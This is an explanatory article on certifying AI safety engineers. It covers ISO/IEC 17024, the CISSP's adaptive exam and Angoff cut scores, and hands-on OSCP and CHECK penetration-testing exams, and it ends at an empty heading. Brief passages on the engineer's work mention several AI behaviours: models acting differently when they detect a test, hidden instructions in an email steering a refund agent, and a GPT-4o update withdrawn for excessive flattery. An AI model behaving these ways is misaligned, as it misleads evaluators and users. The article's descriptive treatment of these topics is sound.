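# Professional certification and competence standards for AI safety engineers

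## What it means to certify a person, and what an AI safety engineer does

A professional certification is a statement by an independent body that a person has been assessed and meets a stated standard of competence. Energy auditors, medical laboratory scientists and information security specialists can all earn one. Several organisations sell examinations in AI security and AI governance, but no established professional body yet certifies AI safety engineers. These engineers design, test, monitor or evaluate AI systems to prevent serious harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended goals.

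Certification is meant to help employers and regulators know whether a person can judge if an AI system is safe enough to release. An employer who hires someone to make that decision, or a regulator who receives that person's report, can rarely check the judgement itself. Employers usually hire such a person because they lack the expertise to make the judgement themselves.

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) treats certification as a remedy for gaps between what insiders and outsiders know. It uses two terms from management research. A credence attribute is a quality that outsiders can detect only as a trend over repeated observations, such as whether a system is fair. A Potemkin attribute is one that outsiders cannot detect at all without inside information, such as how rigorously a developer tested a product before release. An engineer's competence looks most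 like a credence attribute, because it shows over many judgements, and someone who hires one engineer or reads one report sees too few of them. Serious accidents may also be so rare that an engineer with poor judgement goes years without a visible mistake. A certifying body can at least gather evidence that no single employer could.

### Kinds of credential

People often use the terms for credentials interchangeably. The examples in the first three rows of this table come from Workcred's *How Do Credentials Differ?* (2018), a one-page American chart. The Institute for Credentialing Excellence's *Basic Guide to Credentialing Terminology* (2020) defines all five terms.

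| Credential | Who grants it | What it means | Can the holder lose it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate of completion | A training provider, employer, union or industry association | The holder finished a course and passed its test | No | A machinist's course certificate |
| Certification | An independent certification body | The holder meets a standard of competence, wherever he or she learned the work | Yes, by lapse or withdrawal | Medical Laboratory Scientist |
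| Licence | A government agency | The holder may legally do the work | Yes | Electrician |
| Registration | A government agency | The holder's name is on an official list | Yes, it is time-limited | Drone flyers in the UK |
| Accreditation | An accreditation body | A certifying body itself follows a recognised standard | Yes, it is time-limited | The ANSI National Accreditation Board's recognition of the CISSP, an information security certification |

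In a young field, where courses come before professional bodies, the most important distinction is between a certificate of completion and a certification. The Institute for Credentialing Excellence's *Understand the Difference Between a Certificate and Certification Program* says that the test at the end of a certificate course measures what the course set out to teach, while a certification examination is independent of any particular course. A certificate in AI safety may therefore be good evidence that its holder learned the syllabus, but it does not show that the syllabus matches the job.

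The terms "licence" and "certification" are also sometimes swapped. American states often call a teacher's credential a certification, but the US Bureau of Labor Statistics classes it as a licence because a state issues it and the law requires it. Licences are far more common than certifications. By the bureau's figures, 21.4 per cent of American wage and salary workers hold a licence, while 2.5 per cent hold a certification and no licence. Registration can fall anywhere between the two. Some registers accept anyone who files the form, but British drone registration works much like a licence. Winfield and Studley (2023) note in *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* that it has been illegal since November 2019 to fly a drone without first registering and taking a theory test.

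All of these except accreditation apply to a person. Other schemes certify products or organisations, under separate international standards. CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 17024:2026* (2026) is the European edition of the standard for certifying people, while ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products and ISO/IEC 17021 covers bodies that certify management systems. A care robot can conform to the safety standard for personal care robots, and its manufacturer can hold an ISO 9001 certificate for quality management, but neither shows that anyone at the firm could design a sound test of the robot's software. Similarly, an engineer's competence does not show that the product is safe or the firm well managed, because even a highly competent engineer may have three days for a job that needs three months, or may advise against a release and be overruled.

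### From the job to the award, and after

ISO/IEC 17024 sets the rules for bodies that certify people. ISO and IEC, the two international organisations that write most technical standards, published the third edition, *Conformity assessment* (2026), in March 2026. It keeps the main clause headings of the two drafts they circulated in 2025. Those drafts and American credentialing practice show the order in which a certification body has to work.

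Certification begins with a job task analysis, a structured study of what tasks a job involves and how much each one matters. Usually a panel of practitioners lists the tasks, and a larger group of practitioners then rates them in a survey. In the earlier of the two drafts, ISO/IEC (2025) expected the analysis to identify the tasks, the competence each one needs and any prerequisites, to confirm the content of the examination, and to settle how often holders must renew. In its review guidance, the US Department of Defense treats five years as the normal interval for repeating the study and expects a shorter one where the job changes quickly. Five years is a long time in AI safety engineering, given that ChatGPT did not exist five years ago.

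The certifying body uses the tasks to derive a body of knowledge, the published list of what a practitioner should know and be able to do. An exam blueprint then sets each subject's share of the exam. ISC2's *CISSP Certification Exam Outline*, for instance, gives 16 per cent to security and risk management and 10 per cent to asset security. Practitioners write questions to fit the blueprint. Many certifying bodies first test new questions on real candidates, without counting the answers towards their scores, and drop questions that fail to separate stronger candidates from weaker ones.

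Then somebody has to decide how many right answers are enough. This number is the cut score, and one common way to set it is the Angoff method. Experts picture a candidate who is only just competent and estimate, for every question, the probability that such a candidate would answer it correctly. The body averages the experts' estimates for each question and adds up the averages:

cut score = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

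where pᵢ is the average estimate for question i. If a three-question test has averages of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the cut score is 2.1 out of 3, or 70 per cent. The arithmetic is trivial, and all the difficulty lies in the imagined candidate. Surgeons have generations of trainees to picture. Experts in AI safety would first have to agree on what a barely competent colleague looks like, and no shared standard exists from which they could start.

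The body must also choose how to combine scores from the parts of the examination. Under compensatory scoring, only the total counts, so a candidate can make up for a weak result in one subject with a strong one in another. Under conjunctive scoring, the candidate must pass specified parts separately. With compensatory scoring, a safety engineer who writes excellent tests could pass without knowing how to monitor a running system.

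Passing an examination does not by itself earn a candidate the credential. *Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook of testing, describes the final step of credentialing as verifying everything that the job requires, which can include education as well as examinations. Many certifying bodies also ask for years of experience. When a scheme is new, its first examiners cannot already hold the credential. Some bodies solve this problem by grandfathering, which means granting the credential to established practitioners without an examination, so the first holders are certified on reputation alone.

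Certified people must renew their certification at set intervals. In ISO/IEC's February 2025 draft, the length of the interval was meant to reflect changes in technology and the risks that an incompetent person would create. A holder's own declaration of continued competence did not count as an impartial assessment. The certification body must also be able to suspend or withdraw certification, under a legally enforceable agreement that the holder will then stop using the title. This power is the clearest difference between certification and a certificate of completion, which cannot be revoked, according to Workcred's chart.

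### What ISO/IEC 17024 demands of the certifying body

Most of the standard concerns the certifying body's independence. The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), requires the body to be a legal entity that others can hold responsible and forbids it to delegate decisions to grant or withdraw certification. The body must not let commercial or financial pressure compromise its impartiality, and it must monitor its own relationships, including commissions for referring applicants. It must also monitor whether its examiners judge reliably and fairly. The earlier draft also required the scheme's developers to represent everyone with a significant interest "without any interest predominating", which would be hard to achieve in AI safety because a handful of laboratories employ many of the experts.

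ISO/IEC's final draft has a separate clause on training. An organisation that sells both a course and the examination has a reason to make the examination easy for its own pupils, or to make the course look indispensable. The draft allows an organisation to offer both, but calls this "a threat to impartiality" and attaches conditions. The certification body must document the threat and show how it controls it, keep its certification work independent of the teaching, and never suggest that buying both brings an advantage. It may not require candidates to take its own course where an equivalent exists elsewhere. Examiners may not examine candidates they have trained unless the body can show how it controls the conflict. The February draft was stricter about the final decision, which only people who had neither trained nor examined the candidate could make.

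An accreditation body checks whether a certifying body meets these requirements. IAS (2026), an accreditor, gives the certifying bodies it accredits until 27 March 2029 to move to the new edition, so for some years accredited certifications will rest on either the 2012 or the 2026 text. Under both editions, accreditation covers how a body decides what to examine and how it runs the examination, but the standard does not list what an engineer, a welder or an auditor should know. Its introduction also states that a field must distinguish cases where certification is justified from cases where another form of qualification would be better.

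### Validity and reliability

The quality of an examination depends on its reliability and validity. Reliability is the degree to which the same candidate would get the same result on another form of the examination, on another day or from another marker. For a pass-or-fail credential, the important measure of reliability is decision consistency, the share of candidates who would get the same pass-or-fail result if they took the examination twice. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a result, such as an employer's conclusion that someone who passed can tell whether a model is safe to release.

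An examination can be reliable without being valid. A hundred multiple-choice questions on machine learning vocabulary would probably rank candidates in much the same order every time, but examiners would learn little about who could spot a badly designed test. Validity does require reliability, because if two markers regularly disagree about the same answer, the result cannot support a conclusion about anyone.

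The Institute for Credentialing Excellence defines validity by the evidence supporting the decision to award a credential. ISO/IEC's final draft defines it more narrowly, as evidence that an assessment measures what the certification scheme says it should measure. Under that definition, a vocabulary test is valid if the scheme promises a vocabulary test. Cihon and colleagues call this danger means-ends decoupling, in which people meet a certification's criteria but the certification doesn't achieve its purpose. They distinguish it from symbol-substance decoupling, in which holders don't even meet the criteria. Careful administration can prevent most symbol-substance decoupling, but preventing means-ends decoupling requires knowledge of the job.

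### The work of an AI safety engineer

Few people have the title "AI safety engineer". AI laboratories and government institutes recruit for the work under titles such as research engineer, red teamer or member of a safeguards or alignment team. Much of the work becomes public in system cards, the reports that laboratories publish with new models. The work has five main parts, and one person rarely does all of them.

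Evaluation is the planned testing of what a model can do or tends to do. The engineer picks a harmful ability, such as helping someone break into computer networks, builds tasks that would reveal it, gives the model suitable tools and scores the attempts. The results are hard to interpret because a failed attempt may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the engineer gave it poor tools, or that the model behaved differently because it detected a test.

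Safeguards are meant to prevent a model's capabilities from causing harm. They include training that makes a model refuse certain requests, separate classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, and limits on which files or accounts the model can reach. An engineer who builds safeguards has to measure how many dangerous requests still get through and how many legitimate ones are blocked. Monitoring takes place while the system is in use, and includes reading logs, running a second model to flag suspicious actions by the first, and deciding which alarms justify shutting something down.

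Some engineers analyse a model's internals, the numerical activity inside the network as it produces an answer. They may train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect from that activity whether the model is treating a statement as false, and then alter the activity to see whether the model's behaviour changes. These methods are new, and a probe that works on one set of examples may fail on another. Finally, engineers write or review safety cases, which are written arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. Reviewers look for steps in the argument that the evidence does not support.

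AI safety engineering overlaps with AI security and AI governance but has a different focus. Suppose a shop lets an AI agent answer complaints and pay refunds. A security engineer worries about an attacker who steals the model or hides instructions in an email to extract money. A governance specialist asks who approved the agent, which laws apply to it and what records the shop keeps. A safety engineer may help with both, but also asks whether the agent will pay refunds it should refuse, even when nobody is attacking it and the paperwork is in order.

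An AI safety engineer's job is hard to examine because of incomplete specification, which means that nobody can write down in advance what a system should do in every situation, or infer from its design what it will do. A developer who wants a helpful and honest assistant cannot write a rule for every conversation, so the developer asks people to rate the model's answers and trains the model towards answers that earn high ratings. People sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so the model learns to please. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model excessively flattering.

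Inspecting the code of such a model would not reveal an instruction to flatter, because no line contains one. Testing against written requirements, the mainstay of functional safety engineering, helps only where somebody thought to write the requirement. The engineer has to choose what to test without a complete list, then judge how far good results extend to untested situations. Two capable engineers can disagree about that even with the same results, so examiners have no obvious answer key.

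## How the CISSP examination is built and maintained

Information security is the field closest to AI safety engineering that has a long-established certification. Security specialists cannot list every possible attack in advance either, because attackers keep inventing new ones, but they do have an examination with an answer key. The best-known certification is the Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP), owned by ISC2, a non-profit membership body based in the United States. Several professional groups founded ISC2 in 1989 as the International Information System Security Certification Consortium, because employers had no common way to recognise a competent security specialist. The groups wanted a credential that did not depend on any one vendor's products.

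The CISSP followed in 1994. It now has more than 190,000 holders in over 170 countries, according to *30 years of change. One credential still leads* (2026), an ISC2-sponsored article in Help Net Security.

### Eight domains, revised every three years

The CISSP's body of knowledge has eight subject areas, which ISC2 calls domains. ISC2 last changed the domains' weights in April 2024, and those weights were still on its website in August 2026.

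| Domain | Weight from May 2021 | Weight from April 2024 | Examples of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security and Risk Management | 15% | 16% | Ethics, law, threat modelling, supplier risk |
| Asset Security | 10% | 10% | Classifying, keeping and destroying data |
| Security Architecture and Engineering | 13% | 13% | Cryptography, secure design, fire suppression |
| Communication and Network Security | 13% | 13% | Dividing up networks, secure protocols |
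| Identity and Access Management | 13% | 13% | Proving who users are, limiting what they can reach |
| Security Assessment and Testing | 12% | 12% | Penetration tests, log reviews, audits |
| Security Operations | 13% | 13% | Incident response, backups, disaster recovery |
| Software Development Security | 11% | 10% | Secure coding, checking software bought from others |

ISC2 revises its examinations every three years. According to ISC2 (2026), each revision begins with a new job task analysis and ends with a new cut score. In the analysis, ISC2 members compare the credential's current content with the work that security professionals do. If ISC2 keeps to this cycle, the next outline is due in spring 2027.

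The 2024 revision moved one percentage point from software development to risk management and left the other six weights unchanged. One point is about one scored question on the longest version of the examination. ChatGPT was released between the previous outline and this one, but ISC2's published 2024 outline mentions AI in only two places. It lists AI with cryptocurrency and blockchain among the emerging technologies for staff awareness training, and again among tools for detecting attacks.

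Domain weights are an imprecise measure of change, because question writers can replace a domain's content without changing its weight. ISC2 has mostly handled AI this way. In April 2026 it published guidance showing where AI topics fit within more than 50 existing domains across all its certifications. It also expects to launch a separate AI security examination in early 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *First ISC2 AI Security Certification Expected for Early 2027* (2026). In 2026 it made more visible changes to its entry-level examination, Certified in Cybersecurity, keeping the five domains but renaming, reorganising and expanding several of them (ISC2, 2026).

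Stable weights may suit a field whose main principles are old. The rule that users should have only the access their job requires was sound advice decades ago and still is. But a study of what practitioners already do will always lag behind current work, because a new task appears in the results only once enough people perform it. The method also records common practices whether or not they prevent attacks.

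### How the adaptive test works

The CISSP examination is adaptive, meaning a computer picks each question to match the ability the candidate has shown so far. The older fixed-form examination had 250 questions and a six-hour limit. According to ISC2's *CISSP Computerized Adaptive Testing*, the adaptive version has 100 to 150 questions and takes at most three hours. ISC2 has used the adaptive format in every language since April 2024 and has extended it to three of its other examinations (ISC2, 2025). On the CISSP, 25 of the questions are unscored trial questions that candidates cannot identify, so only 75 to 125 answers count towards the result.

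The test begins with a question well below the passing standard. After each answer, the computer re-estimates the candidate's ability from all the answers so far and the difficulty of the questions. It then looks for a question that the candidate has about a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly, because a question that someone is almost certain to get right, or almost certain to get wrong, would add little information.

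ISC2 gives no scoring formula in this explanation, but the Rasch model, the simplest in common use, shows how such a test can work. It puts ability and difficulty on the same scale:

P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the candidate's ability and b is the difficulty of the question. When the two are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. When ability is one unit higher, it is 73 per cent.

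Let 0 be the passing standard, and imagine a candidate who correctly answers a question of difficulty −1 and another of difficulty 0, then misses one of difficulty 1. The computer looks for the ability at which the expected number of correct answers equals her actual number, which is 2:

1 / (1 + e^−(θ + 1)) + 1 / (1 + e^−θ) + 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − 1)) = 2

The solution is about 0.80, so her next question has about that difficulty. If she gets it right, her ability estimate rises to about 1.45; if she gets it wrong, it falls to about 0.22. These are large changes, and after three answers the margin of error is still about 2.5 units in each direction. Later answers move the estimate less because each is a smaller share of the total.

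Strong and weak candidates both answer roughly half their questions correctly, because the questions get harder for strong candidates. Only the difficulty of those questions separates the two groups. Candidates cannot return to an earlier question, because later questions depend on the answer they gave. Throughout the test, the computer keeps each domain's share of the questions close to its published weight.

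The test can stop at any point from the hundredth question onwards, once the computer estimates with 95 per cent confidence that the candidate's ability is above the passing standard (a pass) or below it (a fail). NCSBN, which runs the licence examination for American nurses, uses the same kind of 95 per cent interval to explain its own adaptive test.

The Rasch model also shows how fine a distinction the test can draw. If every question gives the candidate a 50 per cent chance, then after n scored answers the margin of error is

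1.96 × 2 / √n

This comes to 0.45 after 75 scored answers and 0.35 after 125. A candidate 0.45 above the standard would have a 61 per cent chance of correctly answering a question that a barely competent candidate has a 50 per cent chance of getting right. The shortest test can therefore settle the result for candidates whose estimates are at least 0.45 from the standard. A real test is slightly less precise, because the computer cannot always find a question of the ideal difficulty in the required domain.

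After 150 questions, some candidates' ability estimates are still too close to the standard for a decision with 95 per cent confidence. These candidates pass if their final estimate is at or above the standard and fail if it is below. A candidate whose true ability is exactly at the standard has about an even chance of passing. The 95 per cent figure therefore applies only to the clearer cases, though every examination with a pass mark has this problem with borderline candidates.

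A candidate who runs out of time with fewer than 75 scored answers fails. One with 75 or more passes only if their ability estimate stayed above the passing standard throughout the last 75. Guessing quickly to finish is a bad tactic because wrong answers lower the estimate and lead to easier questions.

ISC2 publishes a passing grade of 700 points out of 1000, which marks the passing standard on a reporting scale. It cannot mean 70 per cent of the questions, because nearly everybody answers about half of them correctly. For its fixed-form examinations, ISC2 explains that it converts the number of correct answers to this scale so that 700 always represents the same standard. A candidate might need 78 correct answers to score 700 on a harder paper and 82 on an easier one.

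Candidates who pass the CISSP do not receive a score, so an employer can't distinguish a narrow pass from an excellent one. A pass also doesn't show competence in every domain, because the scoring is compensatory, meaning that strong results in some domains can offset weak results in others. Software development security supplies only seven or eight of the scored questions in the shortest test. Someone who did badly on those questions could still pass and take a job reviewing software.

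### Setting the cut score

The computer compares candidates with a passing standard that people have to choose. ISC2's *Candidate Information Bulletin* (2024) describes a modified version of the Angoff method for choosing it, in which a panel of CISSP holders acts as the judges. A psychometrician, a specialist in measurement by examination, trains the panel and guides the discussion.

The original Angoff method needs only one estimate per question from each judge. Modified versions usually add discussion, feedback and further rounds. *Standard Setting Overview for Credentialing Programs* (Fabrey, Dwyer and colleagues, 2018) recommends at least two rounds. The judges first agree on what a minimally qualified candidate can do, for example by listing the tasks a newly certified person should manage without supervision. They then practise on a few questions until their estimates fall within perhaps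 20 or 30 percentage points of one another. Some panels do not see the correct answers in the first round, because a question looks easier to someone who knows the answer.

The following table works through the method with invented numbers for four judges and five questions.

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Judge D | First average | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
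| 2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Total | 3.10 | 3.15 | 3.40 | 3.15 | 3.20 | 3.05 |

The first round gives a cut score of 3.20 out of 5, or 64 per cent. The judges then discuss question 3, where judge B's estimate is far from the others'. Everybody at the bank where he works uses the technique being tested, but the other judges persuade him that a newcomer elsewhere might never have come across it. He lowers his estimate from 0.80 to 0.60, which brings the question's average down to 0.55.

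Next, the psychometrician shows the panel how real candidates performed. Only 45 per cent of them answered question 4 correctly, so the judges reduce their average for it to 0.50. The new total is 3.05, or 61 per cent. On a paper with 125 questions, the same drop of three percentage points would lower the pass mark by nearly four questions.

Experts disagree about whether judges should see such data. Fabrey and colleagues cite one experiment in which judges who saw the real difficulty figures agreed more closely with one another and with the figures. In another, the figures influenced judges about a quarter of the time, and the average change was small. Showing judges the figures prevents wild estimates, but it also pulls the standard towards what current candidates can do, even though the panel is supposed to decide what the job requires.

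A panel's cut score of 3.05 on a five-question test has to be rounded to a whole number. Candidates need four correct answers if the organisation rounds up and three if it rounds down. Rounding matters little on a longer test, but somebody still has to decide whether to accept the panel's number. Fabrey and colleagues call this a policy decision, because there is usually no outside measure that could show one cut score to be more correct than another. They repeat a saying among psychometricians that standard setting is "arbitrary but not capricious". For ISC2's fixed-form examinations, a committee of its board members receives the panel's recommendation and makes the final decision.

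Candidates taking an adaptive test answer different questions, so a count of correct answers cannot serve as the passing standard. The standard is usually the ability at which a candidate would be expected to score 3.05 on the questions the judges reviewed.

ISC2's description leaves out the size of the panel, its estimates and the disagreements between judges. Outsiders can see that the procedure is respectable, but they cannot examine the panel's idea of minimal competence. The judges are all CISSP holders in good standing, so they know the field, but this also means that people who already have the credential decide how difficult it should be for others to get it. Fabrey and colleagues recommend including recently certified people on such panels, because experienced practitioners may have unrealistic expectations of newcomers.

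### Experience, endorsement and renewal

Besides passing the examination, candidates need five years of full-time work in at least two of the eight domains. They can substitute a relevant degree or another approved credential for only one of those years. ISC2's *CISSP Experience Waiver Changes Coming (April 2026)* announced a shorter list of credentials that qualify for this waiver. Part-time work and paid or unpaid internships count in proportion.

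People who pass the examination without the required experience can become Associates of ISC2, and then have six years to gain it. They can show employers that they know the material, but they cannot call themselves CISSPs. Separating the examination result from the title is useful in a field where many able people are young.

An ISC2 member in good standing must then endorse the application within nine months, confirming that the candidate's account of their experience is true to the best of the endorser's knowledge. Candidates who do not know a member can ask ISC2 to act as endorser. ISC2 also audits a random sample of applications. These checks can expose an invented employment history, but they are less useful for judging how well the candidate did the job, because the five-year experience requirement does not measure the quality of the work.

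Every new member must also accept a code of ethics with four canons, which require members to protect society and the infrastructure, act honourably and legally, serve the people they work for competently, and advance the profession. A security specialist whose employer wants to conceal a serious weakness could cite the duty to society, which the code lists first, though the duty to the employer may seem to favour concealment. Members who knowingly violate the code face a peer review panel and can lose their certification.

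To renew the CISSP, holders must earn 120 continuing education credits every three years and pay an annual fee, which was $135 in 2024. They can earn credits by attending conferences and webinars, publishing articles or helping to write examination questions. Forty credits a year is a serious commitment, but attending a conference shows little about what a holder learned there.

A holder who doesn't earn the required credits or pay the fee has 90 days to catch up. After that, ISC2 suspends the certification for up to two years. If the holder doesn't supply what is missing in that time, ISC2 terminates the certification, and the former holder must pass the examination again to regain it. ISC2 can also revoke every certification a person holds if it finds cheating or other irregularities in an examination. A holder who earns the credits, pays on time and behaves honestly can remain a CISSP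 for an entire career without retaking the examination.

### How employers and governments use it

According to the article that ISC2 sponsored, employers on LinkedIn request the CISSP three times as often as any other security certification. A recruiter with 300 applications can use it to shorten the list without understanding much about security. Each person left on the list has passed a broad examination, had someone endorse their five years of experience, and kept up the renewal requirements. That information is useful, but filtering this way excludes good people who never took the examination.

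In 2005 the US Department of Defense issued a manual, 8570.01-M, that listed approved certifications for different levels of security work. People in those posts, including contractors, had to hold a certification from the relevant list. The CISSP was on the lists for several senior technical and managerial levels, so the rule created a steady demand for the examination, whatever individual managers thought of it.

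Manual 8140.03 replaced those rules in 2023. It sorts the workforce by role and accepts approved education or training in place of certification for the basic qualification. It also requires people to qualify on the job. The department still recognises the CISSP for many roles, but no longer treats an examination as enough to show that someone can do the work.

### Knowledge, judgement and security results

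Security specialists often describe the CISSP as a mile wide and an inch deep, meaning that candidates can pass by remembering a great deal of terminology and thinking like a manager, without much technical skill. The exam outline partly supports this complaint. It lists 62 tasks, from choosing cryptography to protecting staff who travel, and candidates answer between 75 and 125 scored questions, an average of one or two per task. The exam covers penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, but candidates don't have to do any, and other, hands-on examinations test that skill.

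ISC2 says, in an article it sponsored, that the CISSP emphasises "judgment over memorization" and requires verified experience as well as the examination. The claim about judgement is plausible for some questions. Suppose malicious software has infected a payroll server, and the candidate must choose whether to first wipe the machine, disconnect it from the network, restore last night's backup or call the police. Disconnecting it is the best choice because it stops the infection from spreading and preserves the evidence. A candidate who understands incidents can work this out without having memorised a rule.

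In a question about responding to an infected server, the candidate is told about the infection and chooses from four answers. At work, somebody has to notice the infection first, perhaps from a few odd lines among millions in a log, and then think of a good response. ISC2 also uses some other formats, such as putting steps in order or marking a point on a diagram, but these too supply the materials for the answer. The examination can test whether someone recognises a sensible decision, which matters a good deal for a security manager, but not whether that person would find the problem.

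The CISSP's five-year experience requirement helps show that a candidate can find problems only if those years taught the candidate how to do so and somebody checked. The certification's breadth is arguably a strength for managers, who have to understand the work of several kinds of specialist. However, an employer who treats the credential as proof of deep technical ability is assuming more than its design supports.

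Employers and the public most need to know whether CISSP holders make systems more secure than similar people without the credential. ISC2's sponsored article instead cites the number of holders, demand from employers, industry awards and an average North American salary of $147,757, none of which measures security. Holders have at least four years of experience and often a degree, so many would earn good salaries without the credential. Employers may also pay for the title because government contracts or customers require it.

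A direct study would be difficult, because breaches happen to organisations and many people share responsibility for each one. Firms that hire CISSPs may also have larger budgets, more valuable data and more attackers. A fairer comparison would follow candidates who narrowly passed and those who narrowly failed, since the two groups should have almost equal ability. Any later difference in their work would reflect the effect of holding the credential, including the better jobs it brings. To learn whether higher ability on the examination predicts better work, researchers would need ability estimates for candidates across the whole range, which ISC2 does not report even to candidates who pass.

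They would also need a way to judge the work. The same problem limits how certifying bodies set cut scores. One alternative to the Angoff method takes two groups of real practitioners, one competent and one not, and sets the cut score where the examination best separates them. Fabrey and colleagues say that credentialing programmes rarely use it because it requires a measure of competence other than the examination, which many fields don't have.

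## Hands-on security examinations: OSCP and the British schemes for penetration testers

Unlike the CISSP, the main examinations for penetration testers require candidates to break into a network of vulnerable computers. *CHECK penetration testing*, a page from the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares such testing to a doctor's health check, which finds problems early enough to treat them.

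### The OSCP

The Offensive Security Certified Professional (OSCP) is a certification from OffSec, a security training company. Candidates need no experience or earlier qualification. The practical examination lasts 23 hours and 45 minutes, according to OffSec's *OSCP+ Exam Guide* (2020, last edited April 2026). Candidates connect to a private network and attack six machines.

Three of the machines stand alone and are worth 20 points each, 10 for getting in and 10 for gaining full control. The other three form a small network run with Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's users and computers. The candidate starts on this network with a username and password, as if an attacker had already stolen them, and can earn 10 points for each of the first two machines and 20 for the third.

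The pass mark is 70 out of 100. Strong results can offset weak ones, but nobody can pass without scoring on both the stand-alone machines, which are worth 60 points in total, and the Active Directory network, which is worth 40.

To prove success on a machine, the candidate copies the contents of a small file on it and enters them in a control panel, which does not show whether they are correct. The candidate then has another 24 hours to submit a written report, detailed enough for a competent reader to repeat every step. A candidate can lose all the points for a machine because of a missing screenshot, and OffSec does not accept late additions. Documenting findings has the largest weight in OffSec's breakdown of the examination by subject, at 33 per cent.

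A proctor monitors the candidate's session. Candidates may consult their notes and most websites but may not ask anyone for help. OffSec also bans mass vulnerability scanners and tools that exploit weaknesses automatically. Results arrive within ten business days.

Before November 2024, OffSec awarded only the OSCP, which never expires. Now everyone who passes the examination also earns the OSCP+, which expires after three years. Holders can renew the OSCP+ by passing a recertification examination or another qualifying OffSec examination, or by completing a continuing education programme. An employer can infer little about current skill from the OSCP alone, because its holder never has to demonstrate that skill again.

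In the same revision, OffSec introduced the stolen password in the Active Directory part and abolished the bonus points for course exercises, which had been worth up to 10 points. OffSec said it wanted to assess candidates "more validly and reliably". Removing the bonus points probably helped, since candidates could previously use homework to make up for a shortfall in the examination.

### Who may test British government systems

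In Britain, a hands-on examination is one step towards permission to test government systems. Through its CHECK scheme, the NCSC approves companies to test public bodies and critical national infrastructure. CHECK testers used to qualify by passing an approved examination. In November 2024 the NCSC changed its *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) to require testers to hold a professional title from the UK Cyber Security Council, the profession's self-regulatory body, which holds a royal charter.

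Applicants still need one of the examinations to obtain the title. Two organisations provide them: CREST, an international non-profit body that represents the security industry, and The Cyber Scheme.

| Role in a CHECK team | Examples of accepted examinations | Minimum council title | Deadline for existing testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team leader | CREST's CCT INF (infrastructure) or CCT APP (web applications); The Cyber Scheme's CSTL | Principal | 31 March 2025 |
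| Team member | CREST's CRT; The Cyber Scheme's CSTM | Practitioner | 31 March 2026 |

The title covers more than technical skill. The Cyber Scheme's *Application Guidance for Professional Registration* expects applicants to write clear, accurate reports and to be comfortable presenting findings to senior managers. According to CREST's *CHECK Team Leader and Member requirements are changing*, the NCSC treats the existing examinations as covering most of the technical requirements, which leaves assessors to judge the other competences. The council licenses CREST, among other bodies, to assess applicants, and CREST (2024) developed a method that spares most of them an interview. Because CREST sells the examination, assesses people for the title that depends on it, and represents the companies that employ them, it needs the kind of impartiality controls that ISO/IEC 17024 requires.

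Renewal is more demanding than for the CISSP, whose holders never have to retake the examination. CREST's *NCSC (CHECK)* explains that title holders must pass a recognised technical examination every three years and complete 75 hours of professional development in that time. The leader of a test must also have qualified in the relevant discipline, so someone who passed only the web applications examination cannot lead an infrastructure test.

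CHECK also requires every team leader and member to have government security clearance, and the company to hold a Cyber Essentials Plus certificate for its own systems. According to The Cyber Scheme's *The CHECK Scheme and Professional Titles* (2025), a company must also submit two recent test reports written by its proposed team leader. This lets the NCSC see work the candidate did outside an examination.

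According to Cradduck's *A buyer's guide to CHECK in 2025* (2025), CHECK is mandatory for government and public-sector systems that hold classified data and optional for other organisations. Private firms outside critical infrastructure can hire testers without it. This makes CHECK more like the US Department of Defense's staffing rules than a licence to practise.

CREST's infrastructure examination for team leaders has three parts, and candidates must score at least two thirds in each.

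- A one-hour multiple-choice test carries 60 marks.
- A two-hour written scenario carries 120 marks and covers planning a test, assessing risks and writing up findings.
- A three-hour practical test carries 180 marks, and candidates attack a network from a machine that CREST supplies.

Under this conjunctive scoring, a highly skilled attacker who writes poor reports fails. The OSCP is similar in that it withholds points for undocumented work, but candidates don't have to decide what a customer needs tested.

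### Why marking is easy

When an examiner has planted the weakness, the candidate succeeds by obtaining the contents of a file, so two markers have no reason to disagree about the result. CREST marks its practical test automatically and usually returns results within 24 hours. Human assessors mark the written scenario, and those results can take 20 days.

Some judgement remains in the OSCP too. A marker must decide whether a report is clear enough to follow, and if a candidate disputes the score, OffSec has someone else mark the examination again. The pass mark of 70 is also a human choice, as is the CISSP's own pass mark.

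Unlike CISSP candidates, people taking a practical test have to find the weakness without a list of possible answers. However, knowing that every machine has a way in is a large hint. An OSCP candidate who has found nothing knows to keep looking, while a tester at work who has found nothing after two days has to decide whether to continue.

### Showing that no weakness remains

If an examination machine has six weaknesses and a candidate takes full control through the first one she finds, she earns all 20 points. A real customer would also want to know about the other five, because an attacker needs only one. The NCSC requires CHECK companies to test for all obvious potential vulnerabilities within the agreed scope. If they examine only a sample of the system, they must explain this in their report.

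An examiner could test thoroughness by planting ten weaknesses in a machine and counting how many the candidate finds. Even a high score would cover only the kinds of weakness the examiner thought to plant. The examiner could not grade a candidate's claim that nothing else is wrong, because the machine may contain flaws that nobody has discovered yet.

CREST's written scenario does assess some of the judgement involved, such as how to set the scope of a test. Human markers must grade these answers, so the part of the examination that resembles deciding whether a system is safe lacks the certainty of automatic marking.

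### Few tasks, long days and unpublished pass rates

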